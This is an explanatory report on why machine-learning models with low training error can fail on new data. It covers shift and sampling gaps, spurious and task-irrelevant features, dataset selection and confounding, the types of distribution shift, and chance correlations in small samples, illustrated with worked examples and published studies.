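# Spurious and task-irrelevant features, and why low training error may not carry over to new data

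## What are empirical risk and expected risk, and what comes between them?

Supervised machine learning makes computer programs from examples instead of written rules. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph of a face, with a label, such as "happy" or "sad". A training procedure uses these pairs to produce a model, which is a function that takes an input and returns a label. Developers want to use the model on new, unlabeled inputs, but a model that makes almost no mistakes on its training examples can still make many on new inputs. This often happens when a feature irrelevant to the task correlates with the labels in the training examples.

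Statistical learning theory puts the difference between training and use into formulas. In the early 1990s Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, described learning with three components: a generator of inputs x, a supervisor that returns a label y for each input, and a learning machine that can implement any function f from a given set. Inputs and labels together follow a joint distribution P(x, y), which fixes how often each combination occurs. A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) puts a number on each mistake; the simplest one, the 0–1 loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The expected risk of a model is its average loss over the whole distribution:

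$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

With the 0–1 loss this is the probability of error. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows P. Developers have only a sample of n labelled examples, and the average loss on that sample is the empirical risk:

$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i)$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard training method, means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk from the available set.

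### When ERM works

If a model f is fixed in advance and the examples are independent draws from P, the empirical risk is the average of n independent losses, each with mean R(f). It is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected risk, and by the law of large numbers it converges to the expected risk as n grows. The monograph *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) uses the unbiasedness to motivate ERM.

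ERM, however, picks its model after the sample is in, and among many candidates the one with the lowest training error probably owes part of its score to luck. Convergence for each model separately is then too weak a guarantee. Vapnik gives the condition that suffices and is also necessary, which is uniform convergence: for every ε > 0,

$$\Pr\Big\{\sup_{f}\,|R(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big\}\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

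The largest gap between empirical and expected risk across the set of models has to shrink to zero as the sample grows. When it does, the expected risk of the model that ERM selects approaches the lowest expected risk in the set.

All of this assumes that the examples come from the same distribution that defines the expected risk. In practice, people use whatever examples they can get, and these may come from a different distribution.

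### The shift gap and the sampling gap

Call the distribution that produced the training sample the source, and the distribution on which the model has to work the target. Write R_S and R_T for the expected risks on them. For any fixed model,

$$R_T(f)-\hat R(f)=\underbrace{\big[R_T(f)-R_S(f)\big]}_{\text{shift gap}}+\underbrace{\big[R_S(f)-\hat R(f)\big]}_{\text{sampling gap}}$$

The equation holds trivially because R_S(f) is added once and subtracted once. It is useful because the two brackets have different causes. The sampling gap exists because the sample is finite, and under Vapnik's condition it vanishes as n grows. The shift gap compares two whole distributions and does not depend on n, so for a given model, more data from the same source will not change it. Either gap can be negative (the shift gap is negative when the target is easier than the source), and the two can partly cancel.

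Wang and Mao (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Analysis of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, work with the same quantities, joined by a triangle inequality instead of an equation. They also bound the shift gap. For every model its size is at most

$$\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T\,\|\,P_S)}$$

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how much the target differs from the source and σ reflects how widely the loss can vary (½ for the 0–1 loss). A bound specific to ERM, in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), has three terms: a distance between source and target, the difference between the lowest losses achievable on each, and a statistical error that shrinks as 1/√n. More source data reduce only the statistical error.

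The term "generalization gap" can be confusing because sources define it differently. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses it for the difference between risk and empirical risk when there is a single distribution, which is the sampling gap. *Learning under Distribution Mismatch and Model Misspecification* (2021) uses it for the whole difference between empirical risk on the training sample and risk on the target distribution.

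A difference between distributions can cause much more error than random sampling does. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, collected 10,000 new test images for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Existing models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new images, whereas random sampling of 10,000 images accounts for about one point either way at 95% confidence. The ranking of the models hardly changed and the better ones lost slightly less, which suggests that years of tuning against the old test set were not the main cause. The team therefore attributed the drop mainly to a difference between the distributions, which arose despite their efforts to avoid one. Their explanation is that the new images were slightly harder, so a spurious feature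 need not be involved.

Source data alone cannot show how large the shift gap is. *Efficient and Multiply Robust Risk Estimation under General Forms of Dataset Shift* (2023) states that if the source and target distributions can differ arbitrarily, source data carry no information about risk on the target. Any method for shrinking the shift gap from source data therefore relies on an assumption about how the target can differ from the source.

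### Hair colour and facial expression

*Learning Purified Feature Representations from Task-irrelevant Labels* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of recognising facial expressions from photographs. Unlike smiling, hair colour is irrelevant to this task. But in a small training set, most black-haired people might be labelled "happy" and most white-haired people "sad", and a model can then learn to predict the label from hair colour.

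The following numbers are invented for this report. In both the source and the target, half of all faces are happy and half have dark hair. An expression rule, which looks at the mouth and eyes, is wrong in 10% of cases in both. A hair rule answers "happy" for dark hair and "sad" for light hair, which matches the label in 95% of source cases and 50% of target cases.

| Rule | Source risk | Target risk | Shift gap |
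|---|---|---|---|
| Expression rule | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Hair rule | 5% | 50% | 45 points |

With unlimited source data, the sampling gap is zero and each rule's empirical risk equals its source risk. ERM therefore selects the hair rule, because 5% is less than 10%, but on the target that rule does no better than chance. The optimisation succeeded, yet it selected a rule with a shift gap of 45 points over one with no shift gap. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) makes the general point that ERM minimises only source risk, and the shortcuts that lower it can enlarge the shift term.

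If hair agrees with the label in a fraction p of source cases and q of target cases, ERM with unlimited data selects the hair rule whenever p exceeds 0.9. The shift gap of that rule is p − q. Wang and Mao's bound allows a larger gap. If the two distributions differ only in how often hair agrees with the label, the divergence is about 0.83 and the bound is 64 points.

A model that can use both cues still has this problem. If the cues err independently within each label, then when they conflict in a source photograph, the odds that hair is right are 0.95 × 0.10 to 0.05 × 0.90, or roughly two to one. The most accurate combined rule on the source therefore still follows hair every time.

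A small sample adds a sampling gap to the shift gap. With 20 source photographs, the hair rule has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of making no training mistakes. In that case, its empirical risk is 0%, its source risk is 5% and its target risk is 50%, so the sampling gap is 5 points and the shift gap is 45.

Li and colleagues attribute the problem largely to small training sets, in which they consider some bias in hair colour unavoidable. The decomposition separates two cases that this account does not distinguish. If the photographs were independent draws from the target, any match between hair colour and label would be due to chance, and a larger sample would remove it. But the match would persist in a larger sample if the way of collecting the photographs favoured happy dark-haired people.

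### Core, task-irrelevant and spurious features

A core feature, such as expression here, has the same relation to the label in both the source and target distributions. A task-irrelevant feature carries no information about the label in the target distribution. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data, but that relation does not hold in the target distribution.

Hair colour in the example is both task-irrelevant and spurious, but a feature can have one property without the other. If hair colour had matched the label in only half of the training photographs, it would have been irrelevant but harmless, because using it would not have lowered the empirical risk. A task-irrelevant feature becomes spurious when the training data link it to the label, either because the source distribution contains the link or because a finite sample shows one by chance. Some spurious features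 are not wholly irrelevant. If hair colour agreed with the label in 60% of target cases, it would be weakly informative there, but a model that had fitted the 95% relation would still make many errors. The survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng et al., 2024) excludes this case because its formal definition requires that a spurious attribute not predict the label.

Core and spurious features cannot be told apart by how strongly they are associated with the label in the training data. *FiLoRA* (2026) contains a real counterpart to the hair example, from RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors portraying emotions. Expression features and surface features of the image had comparable mutual information with the label, meaning that they reduced uncertainty about it by similar amounts, even though the use of the surface features was mostly spurious.

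Statisticians use the word "spurious" differently. For them a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, meaning that it arises by coincidence or from a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, give an example where the two senses differ. The range of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because the moon's phase drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so the correlation is spurious to a statistician, but it is stable and a model could predict well with it. Of the 287 machine-learning papers in their sample, only 12 relied on a causal definition. The most common criterion was whether the correlation generalises to unseen data, which 126 papers used, while 104 used relevance to the task.

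Bell and Wang object that researchers rarely say which data a correlation should generalise to, and that no correlation survives every possible change of distribution. Their objection is sound and also applies to the definitions above, because whether a feature is spurious depends on the target distribution we specify. For example, a cow detector can usefully rely on grass if it will only be used on images of pastures.

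### Groups and worst-group accuracy

Average accuracy on the source hides the problem, so researchers divide the data. A group consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature. The hair example has four, if the expression rule errs equally often in each:

| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Expression rule errs | Hair rule errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, dark hair | 47.5% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
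| Sad, light hair | 47.5% | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Happy, light hair | 2.5% | 25% | 10% | 100% |
| Sad, dark hair | 2.5% | 25% | 10% | 100% |

Happy faces with light hair and sad faces with dark hair are the minority groups. They are rare in training, and their hair color suggests the wrong label. Some papers, including *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (2025), call such groups "bias-conflicting" and call groups whose spurious feature suggests the correct label "bias-aligning".

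A model's risk is the sum, over all groups, of each group's share of cases times the model's error in that group. When only the shares differ between source and target, the shift gap is the sum of each group's change in share times its error. For the hair rule, the groups it always gets wrong grow from 5% to 50% of cases, so the gap is again 45 points.

Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. It is 90% for the expression rule and 0% for the hair rule. Average group accuracy, which counts every group equally, is 90% for the expression rule and 50% for the hair rule. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* that a model's risk on its worst group is also its highest risk over all possible mixtures of the groups. If a target changes only the proportions of the groups, the model's accuracy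 on it will therefore be at least its worst-group accuracy. This guarantee does not hold if the faces within a group look different in the target.

The same team built Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs with the backgrounds replaced. The label is waterbird or landbird, the spurious feature is a water or land background, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land. A network they trained with ERM reached 100% accuracy on the training images, an average of 97.3% on test images from the same distribution, and 60.0% on the worst group. If the target distribution contains only that group, the 40-point drop from training accuracy consists of a sampling gap of 2.7 points and a shift gap of 37.3 points.

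On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the corresponding test figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Hair colour is the label there and gender is the spurious feature, whereas in the expression example hair is the spurious feature. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) later reports 98.1% on average and 74.9% on the worst group for ERM on Waterbirds. The two papers' Waterbirds averages differ by less than a percentage point, but their worst-group figures differ by about fifteen, so a worst-group figure for ERM from a single paper deserves some caution.

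### Approximation and estimation error

Learning theory has an older decomposition that is easy to confuse with this one. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2020), in *Generalizing from a Few Examples*, present it in a survey of learning from small samples. Let f° be the best of all functions, f\* the best in the available set and f_n the one that ERM selects. The expected excess risk is then

$$\mathbb{E}[R(f_n)-R(f^\circ)]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f^*)-R(f^\circ)]}_{\text{approximation error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[R(f_n)-R(f^*)]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

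These terms compare different models on one distribution, whereas the shift and sampling gaps compare one model's risk across the sample, the source and the target. The sampling gap links the two decompositions. Because f_n has the lowest empirical risk in the set, its risk on the source exceeds that of the best model in the set by at most twice the largest absolute sampling gap in the set.

That link holds only when the sample comes from the same distribution on which the risk is measured. If the expression rule and the hair rule are the only models available, ERM with unlimited source data selects the hair rule, and its estimation error on the source is zero. On the target, the hair rule has an error of 50%, while the expression rule, the best available model, has an error of 10%. The estimation error on the target is therefore 40 percentage points, and adding more source photographs does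 not reduce it.

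## What makes a training sample differ from the true distribution?

A training sample differs from the true distribution partly by chance and partly because of how people collect and label it. They choose which cases to collect, where, when and with what equipment, and how to label them. Any of these choices can make an irrelevant feature correlate with the label.

### Selection into the dataset

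A dataset contains only the cases that somebody photographed, uploaded or kept. If a case's chance of being included depends on both a feature and the label, the two can become correlated in the dataset even if they are independent in the population.

Take the hair example, again with invented numbers. In the population, hair colour and expression are independent, and each of the four combinations accounts for 25% of faces. Call a face matching if it is happy with dark hair or sad with light hair. A matching face enters the dataset with probability 0.19 and a mismatching face with probability 0.01. Something like this could happen if most of the happy faces came from advertisements in a country where dark hair is common, and most of the sad faces from films made where light hair is common. Then

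$$P(\text{match}\mid\text{selected})=\frac{0.5\times 0.19}{0.5\times 0.19+0.5\times 0.01}=\frac{0.095}{0.100}=0.95$$

This is the source distribution from the earlier tables, with 2.5% of photographs in each minority group. Only the 19-to-1 ratio matters, not the size of the collection. Every photograph is genuine, so inspecting them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Ordinary photo collections have the same flaw. People mostly photograph cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a classifier trained on such pictures may label a cow on sand as a camel. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph labeled "tench", a freshwater fish, that shows a person posing with the catch. ImageNet has no label for "angler" or "person", so a model can use the person only as evidence for one of the existing labels. Flowers often appear in ImageNet's pictures of insects. Insects do visit flowers,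 so part of that correlation exists outside the dataset, and the selection of photographs may only strengthen it.

### Confounding by place or equipment

A confounder is a third variable that influences both the feature and the label. In medical images it is often the hospital, which determines both how the images look and how ill the patients are.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained and tested convolutional neural networks, then the standard image models, on 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of X-rays labelled "pneumonia" was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% in an Indiana network. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the test images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One of its cues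 was a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left and right. Removing the token would not have helped much, because in a sample of NIH images nearly three quarters of the image regions were each enough to identify the hospital.

The team measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

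| Training data | Tested on Mount Sinai and NIH together | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on NIH | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but within each hospital it performed about as well as the network trained only on that hospital's data. Much of the pooled score therefore came from recognising the hospital. A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

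The pooled network's score fell from 0.931 internally to 0.815 in Indiana mostly because the internal score was inflated. Pooling did not harm performance in Indiana, since the pooled network still did better than either single-hospital network. The Indiana score is also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.745 to 0.885, because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia.

A controlled experiment by the same team gives better evidence that the confounder itself can do harm. They drew groups of 10,000 patients from each of the two large hospitals, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied only how the cases were split between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 internally and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 internally and 0.641 in Indiana. The reverse imbalance gave 0.849 and 0.683. As the hospital became more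 predictive of the label, the network's internal score rose and its Indiana score fell, although the Indiana intervals overlap.

Using a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, 41.1% of portable X-rays from inpatient wards had the pneumonia label, against 32.8% of those from the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images with no errors on the test set. The researchers noticed the visible differences only when they looked through the images by hand.

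A model can still work on images from a different hospital. *CheXpedition* (2020) reports that models trained on CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, worked on another institution's images without further training. Heat maps in that study highlighted clinically relevant parts of the image, but this is weaker evidence because Zech and colleagues consider such maps inexact.

### Habits of annotators

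Labels come from people or from software they design, and people's habits can leave clues in the data. The best-known case is in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI and MultiNLI, two standard datasets, researchers showed crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis for each of the three labels. As *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) explains, workers may save effort by reusing the same tricks. For example, a quick way to contradict "a man is sleeping" is to write that nobody is sleeping.

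Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a simple text classifier could find the right label from the hypothesis alone, without seeing the premise, for about 67% of SNLI and 53% of MultiNLI. If the hypotheses contained no clues, the classifier could only guess and would be right about a third of the time. They found that negation and vague wording correlated strongly with particular labels.

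Negation accounts for only a small part of the classifier's advantage. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, counted 206,175 MultiNLI training examples. About 7% contain "nobody", "nothing", "no" or "never", and 76% of those are contradictions, compared with 33% of all examples. But a rule that answers "contradiction" when it finds one of these words and "entailment" otherwise would be right only 38% of the time.

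*Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2018) describes hypotheses made differently, by converting existing question–answer pairs about films. Negation words were no longer among the strongest clues to the label, and the length of a hypothesis had little or no relation to it. The topics also differ, which may explain some of the change, but the result supports the view that the writing task created the negation clue.

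Models trained on data with such clues do not necessarily use them. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) tested models with the premise removed. Three Transformer models, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa, did no better than always guessing the most common label, while an older recurrent network still scored 45%. The paper takes this as a sign that the Transformers do not exploit the clues. That conclusion seems too strong, because the models learned the task from complete pairs and may handle an input without a premise differently. When Zhou and colleagues trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI with ERM and tested it on complete pairs, its accuracy averaged 86.2% but was only 70.8% on the worst of the groups defined by label and negation. Newer models have since replaced these, but the clues are still in the datasets and available to any model trained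 on them.

Labelling software can also introduce systematic differences between datasets. Zech and colleagues extracted the Mount Sinai labels from radiologists' written reports and counted a case as positive when the report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The other two sites applied stricter rules. Some of the gap between pneumonia rates of 34.2% and about 1% may therefore come from labelling. The patients also differed, since Mount Sinai X-rayed many who were too ill to leave the ward, while all of the Indiana patients were outpatients.

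### Change over time and between populations

A sample comes from one period and one population. Later, a disease may take a different course, doctors may test different people, or a hospital may replace its scanners. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a model that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the set from February 2020 to February 2021, from which the training data came, and 0.67 on a set from March 2020 to January 2022. The periods overlap by almost a year and the sets may differ in other ways, so the drop is consistent with change over time but does not prove it.

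Two populations can differ just as much at the same point in time. In the study by Zech and colleagues, the average patient was 63 years old at Mount Sinai and 47 at the NIH. A model can still generalise from one population to another. *CheXpedition* cites a breast-cancer model that was trained only on British data and generalised to American data.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

The causes above describe how a dataset comes about. A second classification describes the mathematical result. The joint distribution of inputs and labels splits into two factors in two ways:

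$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Researchers name a shift after the factor that changes.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the mix of inputs | P(y given x) | Patients are older, but a given X-ray still means the same |
| Label shift | P(y), the frequency of each label | P(x given y) | Pneumonia becomes more common, but looks the same |
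| Concept shift | P(y given x), the label's distribution for a given input | Nothing in particular | A hospital starts to count "possible pneumonia" as pneumonia |

The types can overlap. By Bayes' rule, a change in how common a label is usually changes P(y | x) as well.

A spurious correlation need not involve label shift at all. Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, isolate what does change. Write a for the spurious feature, and S and T for source and target:

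$$P_S(x,y,a)=P(x\mid a,y)\,P_S(a\mid y)\,P(y)$$

$$P_T(x,y,a)=P(x\mid a,y)\,P_T(a)\,P(y)$$

Labels are equally common in the source and the target, and a face with a given expression and hair colour looks the same in both. The only difference is that hair colour depends on the label in the source but not in the target. The selection example fits this description exactly.

Whether this counts as covariate shift depends on the core features. Suppose the expression in a photograph fully determines the label. The label is then a function of the input, so selecting on hair colour and label amounts to selecting on the input. This is pure covariate shift, because selection changes how often each kind of face occurs, but a smiling face is still labelled happy in both distributions, whatever its hair colour.

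Now suppose that the expression leaves some doubt, so that 10% of people who look happy are labelled sad and vice versa, regardless of hair. Selection then changes the meaning of a photograph. In the population, a happy-looking person with light hair is happy with probability 0.9. To get the probability in the sample, multiply each possibility by its chance of selection:

$$P_S(\text{happy}\mid\text{looks happy, light hair})=\frac{0.9\times 0.01}{0.9\times 0.01+0.1\times 0.19}\approx 0.32$$

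The probability that the same photograph is labelled happy is 90% in the source and 32% in the target, although the labelling rules are the same. This is concept shift, because P(y | x) differs between the two.

If the expression fully determines the label, a model that identifies expressions perfectly is the best possible model on both distributions. If it does not, the hair rule is the best possible model on the source distribution, and making a model more capable only brings it closer to that rule.

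### How covariate shift alone can teach spurious features

Zhou and colleagues prove that covariate shift can lead a model to learn spurious features, even though the correct answer for each input stays the same. They compare the training distribution with an "ideal" one in which every combination of label and spurious feature is equally common, as in the target distribution of the hair example.

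Their argument relies on an idea from statistics, the minimal sufficient statistic. Let T(x) be a summary of the input. It is sufficient if the rest of the input adds nothing to the prediction of the label:

$$p(y\mid T(x),x)=p(y\mid T(x))$$

A sufficient summary is minimal if it can be computed from every other sufficient summary, so it carries no excess information. If facial expression determines the label, "smiling or not" is minimal and sufficient on the ideal distribution. "Smiling or not, plus hair colour" is sufficient but not minimal, and hair colour alone is not sufficient.

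Zhou and colleagues define the robust features, T_ideal, as the minimal sufficient statistic on the ideal distribution. A representation T′ contains spurious features if

$$H_{\text{ideal}}(T'\mid T_{\text{ideal}})>0$$

where H is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about T′ that remains for someone who knows T_ideal. Their example from language is that "Don't worry" and "Be calm" have the same meaning but only one contains a negation. Knowing the meaning does not tell you whether a negation is present, so negation is a spurious feature by this definition.

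The theorem assumes pure covariate shift: for every input that occurs in training, p(y | x) is the same as on the ideal distribution. If T_train is the minimal sufficient statistic on the training distribution, then

$$H_{\text{train}}(T_{\text{train}}\mid T_{\text{ideal}})=0$$

T_train is a function of T_ideal on the training data. T_ideal remains sufficient in training, because inputs with the same value of T_ideal have the same label probabilities however often each input occurs. T_train is a minimal sufficient statistic in training, and a minimal sufficient statistic is by definition a function of every sufficient statistic.

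The theorem's guarantee holds only under the training distribution. Suppose the dataset has no mismatching faces, so every happy face has dark hair and every sad face has light hair. Hair colour is then a minimal sufficient statistic in training, and it can be computed from expression, as the theorem requires. On the ideal distribution, expression and hair colour are independent, so a model that uses hair colour has learned a spurious feature. Expression would have worked equally well in training, and the theorem does not let us predict which of the two a model will use.

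According to a corollary, if every input that is possible on the ideal distribution can also occur in training, T_train is minimal and sufficient on the ideal distribution too. In the hair example, selecting mismatching faces with probability 0.01 instead of zero is therefore enough to make hair colour no longer sufficient. Zhou and colleagues point out that real datasets cover only some of the possible inputs, so the condition fails in practice.

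The corollary also applies to a representation that captures everything the input reveals about the label, but real models may not capture all of it. Suppose every photograph shows the expression clearly, but the best available expression rule misclassifies 10% of them. The shift is pure covariate shift and all kinds of faces occur in training, yet ERM still selects the hair rule, because its error is only 5%. ERM does not appear in the theorem. Zhou and colleagues connect the two through further assumptions, including that the network can approximate any function.

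Two other experiments used artificial data. A small recurrent network read sequences of several chunks, each with a number at either end, and had to compute a digit from all of the numbers. In one version, a chunk marked by special letters always gave the answer on its own. The network got 100% right on new sequences of that kind and 10.3% on sequences with random letters, about the same as guessing one of ten digits. In the other version, the last chunk's second number was always larger than its first during training. Accuracy was 99.9% when this held and 14.7% when it did not, because the network had never learned the part of the rule that covers the opposite case. Covariate shift can therefore make a model miss core features as well as pick up spurious ones.

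### What counts as "spurious"

Researchers define a spurious correlation in at least three ways: as one that is not causal, unstable across distributions, or irrelevant to the task. Many papers mix these definitions. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, begins with the statisticians' causal sense and then switches to irrelevance in its formal definition. Murali and colleagues describe spurious features as irrelevant to the learning problem, but formally define them by instability, as features that correlate with the label in training but not in testing. (They add that a spurious feature can be harmless if it is harder to learn than the core one.) Bell and Wang found two more criteria in the 287 papers they reviewed: social or ethical harm (80 papers) and whether a human would use the correlation (53 papers).

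Often the choice of definition makes no difference. The metal token in the X-rays is spurious under all of them, because it does not cause pneumonia, its link to the disease changes from hospital to hospital, and it has nothing to do with the lungs. Other features are spurious under some definitions but not others.

| Correlation | Not causal? | Unstable? | Irrelevant to the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
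| Metal token and pneumonia | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Brightness of the night and range of the tides | Yes | No | No, if the task is to predict tides |
| Chest tube and collapsed lung | No | Depends on the target | Yes, if the task is to diagnose |

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays of the condition show one, and a model may learn to detect the tube because it is easier to see than the collapse. The correlation is causal, since the disease leads to the treatment, and it may hold across hospitals because doctors in many places use the same treatment. Zech and colleagues warn that a model relying on such a cue could generalise well and still have little clinical use, because it would find patients whom doctors have already diagnosed.

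The same model could miss new patients in an emergency department because they have no tube yet. If the target distribution consists of untreated patients, the correlation is unstable as well as irrelevant, and the two definitions agree again. Stability therefore works as a definition if developers specify the target as the patients who need the diagnosis. Testing on more hospitals' archives would not expose the problem, because those archives are full of treated patients.

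## Why does a small sample make irrelevant features look predictive?

Selection can link an irrelevant feature to the label in a dataset of any size. In a small dataset, chance can also create this link, even when the examples are independent draws from the target distribution and the shift gap is therefore zero.

### Coin flips that match the labels

Suppose a developer has 10 photographs of faces, each labelled with one of two expressions. Whether a photograph was taken on an even or an odd day of the month has nothing to do with expression, so this feature is in effect a coin flip for each photograph. It matches all ten labels with probability 1/1,024, and it matches their exact opposites with the same probability. A model can use either pattern, so the feature gives a perfect rule for these photographs with probability 1/512.

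That is unlikely for one feature, but a photograph has a great many. Among 1,000 independent features of this kind, at least one gives a perfect rule with probability

$$1-\left(\frac{511}{512}\right)^{1000}\approx 0.86$$

This rule has an empirical risk of zero and an expected risk of 50%. The whole difference is a sampling gap.

With 20 photographs, the probability of a perfect rule among the 1,000 features falls to about 0.2%. Imperfect rules remain common, however. With a probability of about 92%, at least one feature matches 17 or more of the 20 labels, or 17 or more of their opposites. (Real features overlap, since neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so 1,000 pixels offer fewer chances than 1,000 independent coin flips.)

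Irrelevant features do harm only if ERM selects one over the core feature. Suppose ERM can also choose an expression rule that is wrong in 10% of cases. With 10 photographs, the best irrelevant feature makes fewer training mistakes than the expression rule in about 60% of samples, the same number in another 35%, and more in only 5%. With 50 photographs, the best irrelevant feature typically makes about 13 mistakes and the expression rule about 5, so ERM almost always selects the expression rule. Adding 40 photographs is enough to solve this problem because the way they are collected doesn't favour any irrelevant feature.

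### How large chance correlations become

The same calculation works for features with many possible values if we replace the number of matches with the sample correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives the exact distribution of this correlation when the feature and the response are independent and normally distributed. With n examples, the squared correlation follows a beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (n − 2)/2, which has a mean of 1/(n − 1). A single irrelevant feature therefore has a typical correlation of about 0.1, positive or negative, when there are 100 examples.

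The largest of many such correlations is much higher. Fan, Guo and Hao (2010), in *Variance Estimation Using Refitted Cross-validation in Ultrahigh Dimensional Regression*, show that among p irrelevant features it is approximately

$$\max_{j\le p}|\hat r_j|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

For 1,000 features, this is 0.37 with 100 examples and 0.037 with 10,000. The result assumes that the features and the response are independent standard normal variables, and that ln p grows more slowly than √n.

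*Are Discoveries Spurious?* (Fan, Shao and Zhou, 2015) replaces the assumption of a normal distribution with a weaker one. The examples must be independent draws, the features must be independent of the response, and extreme values must be about as rare as in a normal distribution, as they are for coin flips. But ln p must then grow even more slowly, below the seventh root of n. The paper also gives the limiting distribution of the largest correlation when the features are uncorrelated. With 1,000 features and 100 examples, the median of this distribution is about 0.34, slightly below the value from the simple formula. The approximation can fail for heavy-tailed data.

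These statisticians call a correlation that arises by chance in a sample a "spurious correlation". "Chance correlation" is clearer here.

A model that combines several irrelevant features can fit even better. Fan, Han and Liu (2013), in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis*, simulated 60 examples of 6,400 independent variables and tried to reproduce one variable from four of the others. The best combination of four was practically indistinguishable from the variable itself.

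*Are Discoveries Spurious?* gives a real example with the same structure, using gene-expression measurements from 90 people. The researchers predicted the activity of one gene from 47,292 other measurements, using a regression method that keeps only some of the predictors. It kept 25, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the true ones. If the measurements were independent and irrelevant, the formula would still give a correlation of about 0.49 for the best single one. Fan and colleagues argue that the 0.92 should be compared with the best fit that 25 irrelevant predictors could achieve, given the same number of people and candidates.

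### A bound for every rule at once

The calculations so far concern irrelevant features. A general bound covers any finite set of M rules, as long as the developer fixes the set before seeing the sample. For a single rule f and the 0–1 loss, Hoeffding's inequality limits how often the average of n independent losses strays from its mean:

$$\Pr\{|R_S(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\}\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

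The probability that at least one of M rules strays this far is at most the sum of their individual probabilities:

$$\Pr\Big\{\max_{f}|R_S(f)-\hat R(f)|>\varepsilon\Big\}\le 2Me^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

If we set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε, we get

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, the sampling gap of every rule in the set is therefore at most ε. This includes the rule that ERM selects, even if that rule did well on the training data by chance. For 1,000 rules and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the values are as follows.

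| Examples | Largest sampling gap, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
| 500 | 0.10 |
| 5,000 | 0.033 |

With 10 examples, the bound allows a rule with no training mistakes to be wrong 73% of the time, so it guarantees almost nothing. The 50-point gap in the coin-flip example is within the bound.

Independent irrelevant features come close to the worst case that the bound permits. When the labels are balanced, a coin-flip feature with sample correlation r misclassifies a fraction (1 − r)/2 of the sample, so its sampling gap is r/2. Setting r to √(2 ln p / n) gives a gap of √(ln p / 2n), which is the bound with p in place of 2M/δ.

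Counting rules in this way doesn't give a useful bound for large neural networks. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million rules, so ε drops below 1 only with more than 11 million examples. Such networks can work well with less data, but this bound cannot explain why.

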